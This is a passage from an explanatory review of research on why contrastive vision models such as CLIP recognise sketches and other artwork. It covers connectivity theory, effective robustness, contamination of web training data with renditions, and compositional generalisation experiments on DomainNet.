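All four rows have $\alpha$ and $\beta$ above $\gamma$. DANN made domains about twice as hard to tell apart as SwAV did, but was only slightly more accurate. After learning labels in one domain, it averaged 45.8% accuracy in another, compared with 44.9% for SwAV. CLIP distinguished domains with few errors, and classes with even fewer. Shen and colleagues suggest that captions may contain more information about the class than the domain, which fits the caption argument. They fine-tuned CLIP for this test, so the figures don't exactly describe its original embeddings.

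The researchers also used a dataset of animal photographs to test whether connections between domains cause the transfer. They trained SwAV on only the images whose domain was easiest to identify, which should connect the two domains least. Accuracy in the new domain was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. The borderline images that link two domains therefore seem especially useful.

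Shen and colleagues also measured the angles between linear classifiers trained on SwAV's features. On DomainNet, the weights for recognising a class in one domain had an average cosine of 0.187 with the weights for the same class in another domain, ranging from 0.138 for paintings and clipart to 0.228 for real images and paintings. The average was 0.397 on the animal photographs. Class classifiers and domain classifiers had an average cosine of only 0.018 on DomainNet.

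The cosine of 0.018 is about what unrelated directions would give. SwAV's encoder is a ResNet-50, which normally outputs 2,048 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size have an average absolute cosine of 0.018. So class and domain seem to occupy separate directions. The evidence that domains share class directions is weaker. A cosine of 0.187 is ten times what chance would give, but it corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees. Classifiers fitted to limited data also pick up a lot of noise, so the true directions may be closer.

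### The wildlife-camera failure

Contrastive training doesn't always help much with new domains. In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) studied the recognition of 182 species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Each camera is a domain, with its own location, angle and resolution. They trained on labelled images from 243 cameras and tested on 48 others, using macro F1, a score that combines missed animals and false alarms and counts every species equally. Contrastive pre-training with SwAV raised the score on the new cameras only from 30.4 to 31.2. In a second task, detecting tumours in tissue images from new hospitals, the same approach raised accuracy from 65.2% to 91.4%.

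Qu and Xie estimated the connectivities for both tasks:

| Task | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Tumour detection | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |

Connectivity doesn't convincingly explain the failure on the wildlife data. These data violate the condition because $\beta$ is smaller than $\gamma$, and Qu and Xie take this as support for the theory. But the violation is slight, and each figure averages only 15 pairs of groups. Shen and colleagues also mention a later, more general theory that only needs $\alpha$ to be larger than $\gamma$. The wildlife data easily meet that requirement, with a ratio $\alpha/\gamma$ of 1.5, compared with 1.05 for tumours. On DomainNet this ratio was by far the better predictor of transfer, and by that measure wildlife would have looked like the more promising task.

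While fine-tuning the model, Qu and Xie added the missing connections by pasting animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species. Results on new cameras improved. Image-text training might make such connections without this step, since captions can link two pictures of a zebra however different their backgrounds are.

### Where the theories disagree about feature space

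Because Zhang and colleagues analysed the same kind of loss as Shen and colleagues, we can apply the connectivity graph to captions. Suppose dog photos, dog sketches, cat photos and cat sketches are equally common. Each caption names only the object, with probability $q$, or only the style. Two images are now connected if they can have the same caption, so the relative weights are $\rho=1$, $\alpha=q$, $\beta=1-q$ and $\gamma=0$. The class pattern has an eigenvalue of $2q$, the domain pattern $2(1-q)$ and the mixed pattern 0.

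If 90% of captions name the object, the eigenvalues for class and domain are 1.8 and 0.2. Taking square roots, the difference between styles is a third of the difference between animals, close to the 0.3 in the four-image example. An image's nearest neighbour is then the same animal in the other style, and the domain is still easy to read. If every caption names only the object, the domain pattern vanishes, as Cai and colleagues predict. (Zhang and colleagues' theorem lets an encoder stretch each direction, so a real model need not have these exact proportions.)

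Classifiers can predict an image's domain from CLIP's features, so styles don't merge completely, as they would in the simplest version of the caption argument. This result fits both Cai and colleagues' account and Shen and colleagues', because real captions sometimes name the style. A better test would be to train a model on captions with every mention of style removed, then fit a domain classifier to its features. Cai and colleagues' theory predicts that the classifier will fail unless style is correlated with something the captions still mention. If the connectivity within each domain comes from the images themselves, as in Shen and colleagues' experiments, the classifier should succeed.

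Xue and colleagues' theory predicts that a class's direction leans towards the background the class usually appears with. In the cow example, the text "cow" gives a weight of 2 to the animal and 1 to the background. Shen and colleagues' theory has class and domain at right angles, but it assumes that every class is equally common in every domain. On the web, some classes appear mostly in one style, and their directions may well lean towards it. CLIP's tendency to label doodles "squiggle" and paintings "paintbrush" looks like an example of this. Measuring the angle between each class's text embedding and a domain classifier would show how common it is.

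## How much comes from sketches and paintings in the training data

The caption argument and the connectivity theory both assume a training set that contains sketches as well as photographs, so we can't use either to predict how well a CLIP model would recognise sketches if it had trained only on photographs. Testing this directly would mean finding and removing the drawings and paintings among hundreds of millions of web images, then training a model on the rest. Researchers first looked for the source of CLIP's robustness by varying other parts of its training, and then by removing only the training images most similar to the test images. In 2024, they came close to running the direct test.

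### Effective robustness

A model that is better at recognising photographs is usually better at recognising sketches too, so a high score on sketches may just mean that the model is a good classifier in general. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, allow for this by using effective robustness, a measure from earlier work. Imagine a plot with one point per model. The horizontal axis is accuracy on ImageNet, and the vertical axis is accuracy on a shifted test set such as ImageNet-Sketch. Networks trained on ImageNet fall close to a rising curve, $\beta$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that curve:

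$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

ResNet-101 and OpenAI's best CLIP model of 2021 both score 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-Sketch ResNet-101 scores 25.2% and the CLIP model scores 60.2%. If ResNet-101 is typical of ImageNet-trained networks, a network with that ImageNet accuracy should score about 25% on the sketches. CLIP's effective robustness, which is how far it exceeds that expected score, is then about 35 points. Fitting a classifier to ImageNet photographs lowered this CLIP model's accuracy on the sketches by 2.8 points. Its effective robustness fell by more than that, because its ImageNet accuracy rose and the expected sketch score rises with ImageNet accuracy.

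The measure can make a bad model look good. If ResNet-101 answered at random half the time, it would score about 38% on ImageNet and 13% on ImageNet-Sketch. One of Fang and colleagues' models, trained only on ImageNet images, scores 31.5% and 2.7%. The half-random ResNet-101 would therefore lie well above the curve, although it is less accurate than the original on both datasets. Comparisons are safest between models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

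Effective robustness also isn't adjusted for a model's training data. A network trained on a million sketches gets the same credit for a given score as one trained on none. High effective robustness is therefore compatible with both explanations of CLIP's performance.

### Fang and colleagues' process of elimination

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the contrastive loss, and the wording of the text at test time. Earlier studies had already examined the number of images and found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged, because the model moves along its curve. By this reasoning, adding 400 million images like those in ImageNet would improve a classifier's accuracy without increasing its effective robustness.

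To test the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images from Flickr. The text contained the class name for 94% of them. They then trained one model on the images and captions with CLIP's loss, and another on the same images and their class labels in the ordinary way. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same curve, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

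A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned images from Flickr. CLIP models trained on it have some effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took a model trained on the images alone with SimCLR and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of them, which they labelled by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions did only slightly better, at 37.9% and 19.9%, although the fine-tuned model used language in a much simpler way.

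The researchers also tried more than a hundred wordings of the text at test time. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and random answers would have the same effect. Models trained contrastively on ImageNet images without captions had little or no effective robustness. This left the kind of images in the training set as the main cause.

Xue and colleagues, who credit rich captions and the contrastive loss, could reply that the ImageNet experiment was a poor test of captions. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so its captions could rarely link a drawing to a photograph of the same object. The experiment shows that captions don't make a model robust to drawings when nearly all its training images are photographs, but captions may still help when the training set contains both. The YFCC experiment is more relevant to that possibility, although its class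 labels also came from captions.

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) provide further evidence that captions aren't necessary. They trained a ResNet-50 on 2.4 million labelled images of 100 classes. Its average accuracy on four shifted test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, was comparable to that of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. The comparison favours the label-trained network, which only had to learn 100 classes. Some of its training images also came from LAION and may have included drawings. Neither study established which images in a web collection make a model robust.

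### Removing the closest matches to the test images

Web collections may contain copies of the test images, or pictures very much like them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023).

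Researchers measured the similarity of two images as the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 35% of test sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and 69% of those with a near-duplicate in the training set. This correlation doesn't prove that similar training images caused the higher accuracy, because an odd or badly drawn sketch would be both hard to recognise and unlike anything else on the web. To test for a causal effect, the researchers had to remove similar images and train again.

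They started from LAION-200M, a version of the collection without duplicates and near-duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images. Write $t_i$ for a test image and $s(t_i,x)$ for its similarity to a training image $x$. They removed every LAION image $x$ for which

$$s(t_i,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t_i,z)$$

for any test image $t_i$. Suppose the ImageNet image most similar to a test sketch of a violin is a photograph with a similarity of 0.6. Any LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 then has to go, which probably includes most sketched violins and perhaps some sketched cellos. What remains is no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant removing 8.3 million images, or about 164 per test sketch.

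The table gives accuracies in per cent for CLIP models trained from scratch on the resulting collections.

| Training images | Removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
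| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

Removing the training images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. The resulting model scored 68.34% on ImageNet and 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch. On the curve for ImageNet-trained networks, that ImageNet accuracy corresponds to about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the model still had an effective robustness of about 31 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that similarity to the test images can't be the main reason for CLIP's performance, and that a large and diverse dataset lets it learn features that generalise better.

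Training images similar to a test set did matter more than others. When the researchers removed the 100 million LAION images least similar to a test set, about half the collection, accuracy on that test set didn't fall. Removing the most similar images first lowered accuracy much faster than removing images at random.

### Duplicated images and contaminated domains

The 2023 study removed only sketches that resembled particular test sketches. A sketch of a giraffe, which isn't an ImageNet class, could easily stay in the training set, and so could a sketch of a violin from an unusual angle. A model can still learn from these sketches how pencil lines represent fur, edges and shadows.

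A training set can therefore be free of duplicates and still have domain contamination, meaning that it contains images in the style of the test domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, writing that removing a whole domain would require a nearly perfect classifier for it and that they didn't know where to draw the boundary. It is unclear, for instance, whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph should count as a sketch.

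A year later, Mayilvahanan and largely the same team used the texture rule to draw that boundary in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They re-examined the collections from the first study with the new classifiers. Removing close matches to ImageNet-R had taken out 2.4 million clear renditions and left 13.3 million. Even the collection with no close matches to any of the six test sets was at least 6.4% renditions, or more than 11 million images, so the model that had seemed to generalise so well to sketches had trained on millions of drawings and paintings.

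### Sorting web images into photographs and renditions

The researchers used 13,000 of their 19,000 hand-labelled images to train classifiers, 3,000 to choose among them and 3,000 for a final test. All the candidates started from a large CLIP model, which suits this task only if its features contain information about an image's domain. For natural images, the researchers chose a fine-tuned CLIP encoder with three outputs, one per label. For renditions, they chose a classifier that estimates how much more likely an image is to come from one group than from another.

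Precision is the share of accepted images that belong to the domain, and recall is the share of the domain's images that the classifier accepts. A training set that is supposed to contain no drawings most needs high precision, so the researchers set both classifiers to 98% precision on the 3,000 validation images. This lowered recall, and on the final test images the classifiers accepted only 44% of the natural images and 41% of the renditions.

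The classifiers selected 57 million images from LAION-200M for LAION-Natural and 16 million for LAION-Rendition. The remaining 64% went into neither. With looser settings, the classifiers estimated that renditions make up about 14% of LAION-200M, compared with 1.2% of ImageNet's training set.

At 98% precision, about a million of LAION-Natural's images are not natural, and precision on the final test images was slightly lower, at 95%. Many of the mistakes are probably ambiguous images such as photographs of sculptures, but any drawings among them would make a model trained on LAION-Natural look better at generalising than it is. A check on ImageNet is somewhat reassuring, because ResNet-50s trained on about a million ImageNet images that a classifier had accepted as natural performed about the same as ResNet-50s trained on the usual mixture. A 1% share of renditions therefore made no noticeable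 difference there.

The test sets needed cleaning too, since about a tenth of DomainNet's "paintings" have natural textures. The researchers ran the same strict classifiers on all the test sets and kept only the images that passed. This left 34,564 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch and about half of ImageNet-R.

### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch, all with the relatively small ViT-B/32 encoder. They trained one model on LAION-Natural and another on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. For two more, they replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images with renditions.

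The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The natural average covers ImageNet, DomainNet's real images, and three sets of photographs that include unusual angles and difficult examples. The rendition average covers ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and the other five DomainNet domains.

| Training images, 57 million in total | Natural, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Natural, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
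|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random web sample | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| Natural with 13 million renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Natural with 16 million renditions | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |

On the cleaned tests, the natural-only model recognises photographs slightly better than the random-sample model but gets less than half as many renditions right. The natural-only model scores 22 points lower on renditions than on photographs. The random-sample model scores slightly higher on renditions than on photographs, so the renditions themselves aren't unusually hard.

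Cleaning the tests lowered the natural-only model's rendition score by about four points and the random-sample model's by only one. Photographs mislabelled as renditions in the tests had probably been raising the natural-only model's score. The ordinary benchmarks therefore overstate how well a photo-trained model generalises.

Unlike LAION-Natural, the random sample contains many ambiguous images as well as renditions. The mixtures are a better comparison because they combine only LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point and raised it on renditions by 23 points. Clear renditions are therefore enough to restore the missing accuracy without ambiguous images.

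These experiments don't fully control for which objects appear in the training data. LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition probably contain different proportions of each object, and some DomainNet classes, such as dragons and mermaids, must appear on the web mostly as artwork. A model trained without artwork will have seen few dragons of any sort, so we can learn little about style from its failure to recognise a drawn one. But this can't account for much of the drop, because the natural-only model also had much lower effective robustness than the random-sample models on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, whose classes are nearly all ordinary animals and objects that people photograph.

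On unusual photographs, by contrast, the natural-only model had as much effective robustness as models trained on random web samples. Web photographs are evidently varied enough to help a model recognise objects at strange angles and in strange settings, even without drawings in the training data. The natural-only model loses most of its advantage over ImageNet-trained models only when the style changes.

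### How many renditions a model needs

These results also explain why the 2023 study found such small losses. The random sample of 57 million images contains between 4.5 and 8 million renditions, depending on how strict the classifiers are. Training on it gave 39.58% accuracy on the cleaned renditions, only slightly below the 40.78% from a mixture with 13 million. The gain from additional renditions seems to level off, although the ambiguous images in the random sample may account for some of its accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't test ambiguous images separately, but expect those that combine both kinds of texture to help considerably. Either way, the 2023 study's collection still had more than 11 million clear renditions, so it was unlikely to show what happens without any.

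To find the best mixture, the researchers kept the total number of images fixed and varied the ratio of renditions to natural images. They plotted accuracy on natural images against accuracy on renditions and looked for the point furthest from the origin. The paper's main text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1, but the caption of the accompanying figure gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1. The published conference version has the same contradiction.

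The accuracies in the table don't show which range is right. The mixture with 13 million renditions has a ratio of renditions to natural images of about 1:3.4, and its distance from the origin on the cleaned tests is $\sqrt{38.97^2+40.78^2}\approx56.4$. With 16 million renditions, the ratio is about 1:2.6 and the distance is 57.1. Adding renditions was therefore still helping, but that is consistent with both ranges. LAION-Rendition has only 16 million images, so the researchers couldn't test equal shares at the full size of 57 million. A ratio of 1:1 is the only one within both ranges. The criterion also weights natural images and renditions equally, so someone who mainly wants to classify photographs would choose fewer renditions.

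In another experiment, the researchers added renditions to a fixed set of natural images. When that set was larger, models needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Models must therefore learn things from photographs that they can use for drawings, such as the shape of a violin or the number of legs on a cow. But a small number of renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of photographs did.

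### Is the generalisation an illusion?

In their abstract, Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data creates an "illusion" of generalisation to new domains. The evidence better supports the milder claim on their project page, that images from those domains in the training set significantly influence CLIP's performance.

The best argument for the stronger claim is that the gap didn't close as the dataset grew. The researchers trained natural-only models on 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images, and compared each with a model trained on a random web sample of the same size. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, the natural-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as its counterpart, and this ratio didn't rise noticeably even with fourteen times as many photographs. If enough photographs could teach a model to recognise objects in drawings as well as mixed data can,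 the ratio should have started to rise.

But if the random-sample models got better at recognising renditions as their training sets grew, a stable ratio means that the natural-only models improved in proportion. The rising curve for ImageNet-trained networks also suggests this kind of improvement. Getting better at photographs helps with drawings, but it still leaves a model far behind one that has trained on drawings.

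The natural-only model's score of 17.81% is about 60 times what random guessing would average across the seven rendition tests (about 0.3%). Drawings left in LAION-Natural may explain some of this accuracy, but probably not most of it. Roughly 45% of the random-sample model's accuracy on renditions can be achieved by training on photographs, and the other 55% depends on having renditions or ambiguous images in the training set.

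Mayilvahanan and colleagues group all renditions into one domain, so a model that learned from cartoons and then recognised pencil sketches would count as contaminated in their study but as generalising on PACS. In a smaller controlled experiment, Kempf and colleagues found that accuracy on sketches rose from 19.5% to 30.1% when they added other styles, but no sketches, to the natural training images. Some of what Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute to contamination may therefore be generalisation from one kind of artwork to another. Their experiments show that a model needs some kind of artwork in its training data, but don't establish that it needs examples of every style it can recognise.

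Researchers have since begun to look for tests that web-trained models can't pass just by having seen similar images. Son and colleagues accept that contamination may explain CLIP's apparent generalisation, so they evaluate it differently. *LAION-C* (2025) offers a benchmark intended to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. Neither replicates the natural-only experiment, and there doesn't seem to be a larger version of it.

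The strongest models haven't been tested this way. The original CLIP trained on seven times as many images as the largest natural-only model, and Meta's Perception Encoder trained on about 95 times as many image-text pairs, with a much larger network. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold at that scale, because the ratio was stable and earlier work found that dataset size doesn't affect effective robustness. If the ratio stayed at 0.4, a photo-only counterpart of a model that gets 77% on ImageNet-Sketch would get about 31%. But the ratio may well rise as the better model approaches its ceiling and the photo-only model continues to improve. Testing this would require billions of captioned photographs with almost no artwork among them, and classifiers strict enough to filter out that much artwork keep only about 28% of the web images they sort.

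## Recognising an unseen style, and unseen pairs of style and object

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed nearly all artwork from a training set, so their results don't show how a model performs when it has trained on some artwork but not on the kind in the test. This can happen in two ways. In domain generalisation, a model has to recognise sketches without having trained on any. In the second case, a model that has trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats has to recognise a sketch of a dog. Researchers call this compositional generalisation because only the combination of style and object is new.

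Compositional generalisation means recognising a familiar object in a familiar style when the training data didn't pair the two. For models trained on the web, this is a more realistic problem than recognising an unseen style, because their training data includes many sketches but not sketches of every object. Kempf and colleagues tested both abilities on the same images and found that compositional generalisation is often no easier, even though the model has already been trained on the style.

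### Four training sets and one test

The researchers trained small CLIP models from scratch, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. Every training set included photographs from DomainNet's real domain and ImageNet-Captions, which consists of roughly 460,000 ImageNet photographs whose Flickr text Fang and colleagues had recovered. The training sets differed in what they added from DomainNet's other five domains. DomainNet has no captions, so the researchers wrote them from templates. About half named the style, as in "a sketch of a penguin", and the rest used a neutral word such as "image" or "picture".

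The researchers set aside 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes for testing, including penguin, banana, saxophone and traffic light. When sketches were the test style, they used four training sets. The first had only natural images. The second added clipart, paintings, infographs and doodles of all 345 classes to those images. The third instead added sketches of the other 330 classes, and the fourth added both. Every model then labelled the same sketches of the 15 test classes, choosing from all 345 names, so guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. All the models had seen photographs of these objects.

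The researchers repeated this with each of the other styles as the test style. For comparison, they trained models on all the styles with no classes left out. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training images | Sketch | Clipart | Painting | Infograph | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5 | 20.3 | 34.1 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Natural images and the other styles | 30.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
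| Natural images and 330 classes in the test style | 19.2 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Natural images, the other styles and 330 classes in the test style | 28.1 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| The same with all 345 classes in the test style | 44.3 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 18.8 | 51.5 |

Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. A model trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%, so the other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap. They didn't help with paintings, perhaps because paintings often have about as much detail as photographs and the photo-trained model could already use that detail. The choice of styles matters as well as the number. When the researchers added styles one at a time, clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographs and doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches helped most with clipart.

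A model trained on natural images and sketches of all 345 classes, without the other styles, reached 50.3%, so 44.3% isn't a true upper limit. Because the researchers kept the two training sets the same size, including the other styles presumably left room for fewer sketches.

After sketches of 330 classes were added to the varied training set, accuracy on sketches of the remaining 15 fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. Results varied by about one point between training runs, so the drop could be partly chance, and for clipart and paintings the change was slightly positive. It is therefore safer to conclude that the extra sketches didn't help than that they did harm. Even the lack of improvement is odd, because training on sketches of so many classes should make sketches of other classes easier to recognise.

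Sketches of the tested classes did help. The researchers added between 5% and 80% of them to the training data, and accuracy rose in a roughly straight line, reaching its maximum only when they had added all of them. A few sketches of penguins, together with photographs, were therefore not enough for the model to learn to recognise sketched penguins in general.

### Why sketches of other objects can hurt

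The likely cause is a shortcut. In training, every sketch showed one of the 330 classes, so a model could lower its loss by learning that a sketch is never a penguin. The contrastive loss directly encourages this, because whenever a batch contains a sketch of a duck and a photograph of a penguin, the loss pushes the sketch away from the penguin's caption, and the training data has no sketches of penguins to counteract this.

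Suppose that the shape of a sketched penguin gives it a similarity of 0.26 with "penguin" and 0.22 with "duck". If the model has learned to associate pencil lines with ducks but not with penguins, the style might add 0.05 to the similarity with "duck" and nothing to the similarity with "penguin". The model would then choose "duck", by 0.27 to 0.26. In a model that had never seen a sketch, the style would favour neither name, so the model would answer correctly.

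To test this explanation, Kempf and colleagues replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with ImageNet-Sketch images of classes outside DomainNet's 345. The model could still learn how pencil lines depict objects, but it could not learn to associate any of the class names in the test with sketches. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% when the training data included the other styles, and from 19.2% to 27.1% when it didn't.

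The replacement sketches also covered more classes, about 550 instead of 330, and that variety might explain some of the gain. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the replacement sketches in the training set and gradually removed the sketches of the 330 classes. Accuracy rose fairly steadily, with two exceptions. Since the replacement sketches stayed the same, this is good evidence that the overlap with the answer options itself lowers accuracy.

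So a familiar style helps a model recognise new objects in that style, as long as the style isn't also associated with the wrong answers. In practice, nobody training a general model knows which object names users will ask it to choose from, and web data will always contain sketches of some objects but not others.

Classifiers trained on labels instead of captions are more prone to the shortcut. When trained on the other styles but no sketches, such a classifier scored 27.4% on the 15 sketched classes, not far below CLIP's 30.1%. Adding sketches of the 330 classes lowered its accuracy to 22.2%. For paintings, the same change lowered its accuracy from 35.7% to 28.6%, while CLIP's barely changed. On unseen clipart and paintings, the label-trained classifier was slightly more accurate than CLIP. In these experiments, captions helped more against misleading associations between style and class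 than with new styles. Xue and colleagues' theory would predict roughly this, although they were mainly concerned with backgrounds.

Kempf and colleagues also trained on two larger web collections, CC3M and CC12M, the latter with about ten million images. They report that with CC12M, partial exposure tends to beat no exposure, and they attribute this to the many sketches and clipart images already in the collection. Their figures support the first claim only for the varied training sets, where accuracy on sketches was 51.7% with the 330 sketched classes and 51.2% without. When they added the sketches to CC12M alone, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 41.7%, so the shortcut can evidently still reduce accuracy in a training set twenty times as large.

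The researchers suggest that compositional generalisation could also explain why accuracy fell so little in 2023 when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the closest matches to the test sketches. The comparison is loose because that experiment removed images by similarity, not by class, so some sketches of the tested classes probably remained.

### Features shared between styles

If a model recognises a sketched penguin using what it learned from photographed ones, some of the same features should be active for both. The sparse autoencoder that Kempf and colleagues used to look for such features had a dictionary of 4,096 features for embeddings of 1,024 numbers. For an embedding $a$, it minimises

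$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\hat a$ is the embedding rebuilt from those strengths. The first term keeps the rebuilt embedding accurate. The second makes each active feature costly, so the network uses only a few at a time, and these tend to be easier to interpret than the original numbers.

Training on more styles modestly increased shared features, by about 7 percentage points for clipart and about 4 for sketches. Accuracy also rose more for clipart (6.5 to 9.1 points) than for sketches (about 3).

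That agreement rests on four comparisons. They used models trained on CC12M because the dictionary features for the ImageNet-Captions models were poor, so even the baseline model had seen drawings. The result is consistent with the idea that sharing features helps models recognise objects across styles, but training on more drawings could also have caused both the better recognition and the greater overlap.

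### The Quickdraw failure

Generalisation fails almost completely on Quickdraw's doodles. The model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the other 15. It had learned to recognise doodles, and to recognise penguins in photographs, paintings, clipart and sketches, but it couldn't combine the two to recognise doodles of penguins.

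The shortcut explains only part of this. A model trained on no doodles did better, at 4.8%, and the difference was larger for label-trained classifiers, which scored 10.1% with no doodles and 0.7% with doodles of 330 classes. But even 10.1% is far below the 51.5% that CLIP reached when its training data included doodles of every class.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the problem. Because doodles look so unlike other images, the model may have learned to group them near captions containing "doodle" or "quickdraw" more easily than to place a doodled lion near a caption such as "a picture of a lion". A plot of the embeddings showed the doodles in a region of their own. The researchers then removed every style word from the DomainNet captions and trained another model. Its embeddings mixed the doodles much better with the other domains, as expected if the captions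 had kept them apart, but accuracy fell from 1.7% to 0.7% on the 15 unseen classes and from 50.7% to 46.2% on the seen classes.

The researchers conclude that aligned embeddings don't guarantee generalisation, and that the reason must lie in earlier layers. The first conclusion needs some care, because zero-shot classification uses only the final embedding. If doodled penguins had landed next to photographed penguins, the model would have labelled most of them correctly, so they must have landed elsewhere, perhaps near the ducks or the pizzas. The plot shows that doodles as a group moved into the region that other images occupy, but individual doodles could still be in the wrong part of it. Zhao and colleagues' example with numbers on a line shows the same problem, because its domains are perfectly aligned and yet every target label is wrong.

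The closeness of two domains in the final layer is therefore a poor guide to whether recognition will carry over. That depends on whether each class lines up with its counterpart in the other domain, including classes the model has never seen in the new style. Training can align the doodles of 330 classes individually without teaching the model a general rule for placing doodles of a new class.

### Comparing circuits

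To find out why the model had no such rule, Kempf and colleagues compared how it processes doodles and other images before the final layer, using the model trained on neutral captions. Their first measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), checks whether the same classes resemble each other in both domains. At a given layer, one averages the activations for each class, then makes a table of the similarities between every pair of classes. With $K$ as the table for one domain and $L$ as the table for another,

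$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the two tables rise and fall together. If penguins are close to ducks and far from pizzas among photographs, but the reverse is true among doodles, the score goes down. A shift that is the same for every class leaves the score unchanged, so a domain can be easy to identify and still score highly.

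Doodles had the lowest similarity to the other domains in the intermediate layers, and the gap was wider for the 15 unseen classes.

CKA compares activations but doesn't reveal which of them the model uses for its answer. The researchers therefore also looked for circuits, meaning the neurons and connections that contribute most to a particular output. They built one circuit for each class in each domain:

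1. Estimate how much the score for the class would change if a given neuron's activation were set to zero. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effect from gradients.
2. Keep the most influential tenth of the neurons in each layer.
3. For each of these neurons, keep the three connections from earlier neurons that affect it most.

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the neurons they share and divide by the number that appear in either. If each circuit has 100 neurons and 50 are in both, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. This ignores the connections between neurons, so the researchers added the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel. It gives every neuron a new label made from its own label and those of its neighbours, repeats this for three rounds, and counts how many labels the two circuits have in common. Two circuits score close to 1 only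 if they contain the same neurons connected in the same way.

By both measures, the circuits for doodles had the least in common with those for other domains. Their average Weisfeiler–Lehman similarity was 0.218, compared with 0.268 for the rest. Kempf and colleagues infer that the model had built a partly separate route for doodles. Such a route would work for the 330 classes it had trained on, but it would not use what the model had learned about penguins from photographs.

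This account is plausible. The circuits for doodles had similarly low similarity scores for seen classes (0.218) and unseen ones (0.211), so the low similarity isn't just a side effect of the model failing to recognise the image. But the evidence is correlational. Doodles have no colour, no texture and very few lines, which could cause both unusual circuits and poor accuracy without one causing the other. The other domains also offer little support for a general rule. Painting and sketch circuits had almost the same scores (0.266 and 0.273), yet training on other styles helped a great deal with sketches and not at all with paintings. A convincing test would force a model to process doodles with the same intermediate features as other images, then check whether it recognised doodles of new classes.

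Doodles also stood out in an experiment with a quite different method. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) started with 20 real images for each DomainNet class and used an image generator to produce more training pictures in other styles. Classifiers improved considerably on clipart, paintings and sketches but only a little on Quickdraw's doodles. According to the paper, the generator probably can't produce drawings that simple. If so, the classifiers had no doodle-like pictures to learn from.

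### New combinations in larger models

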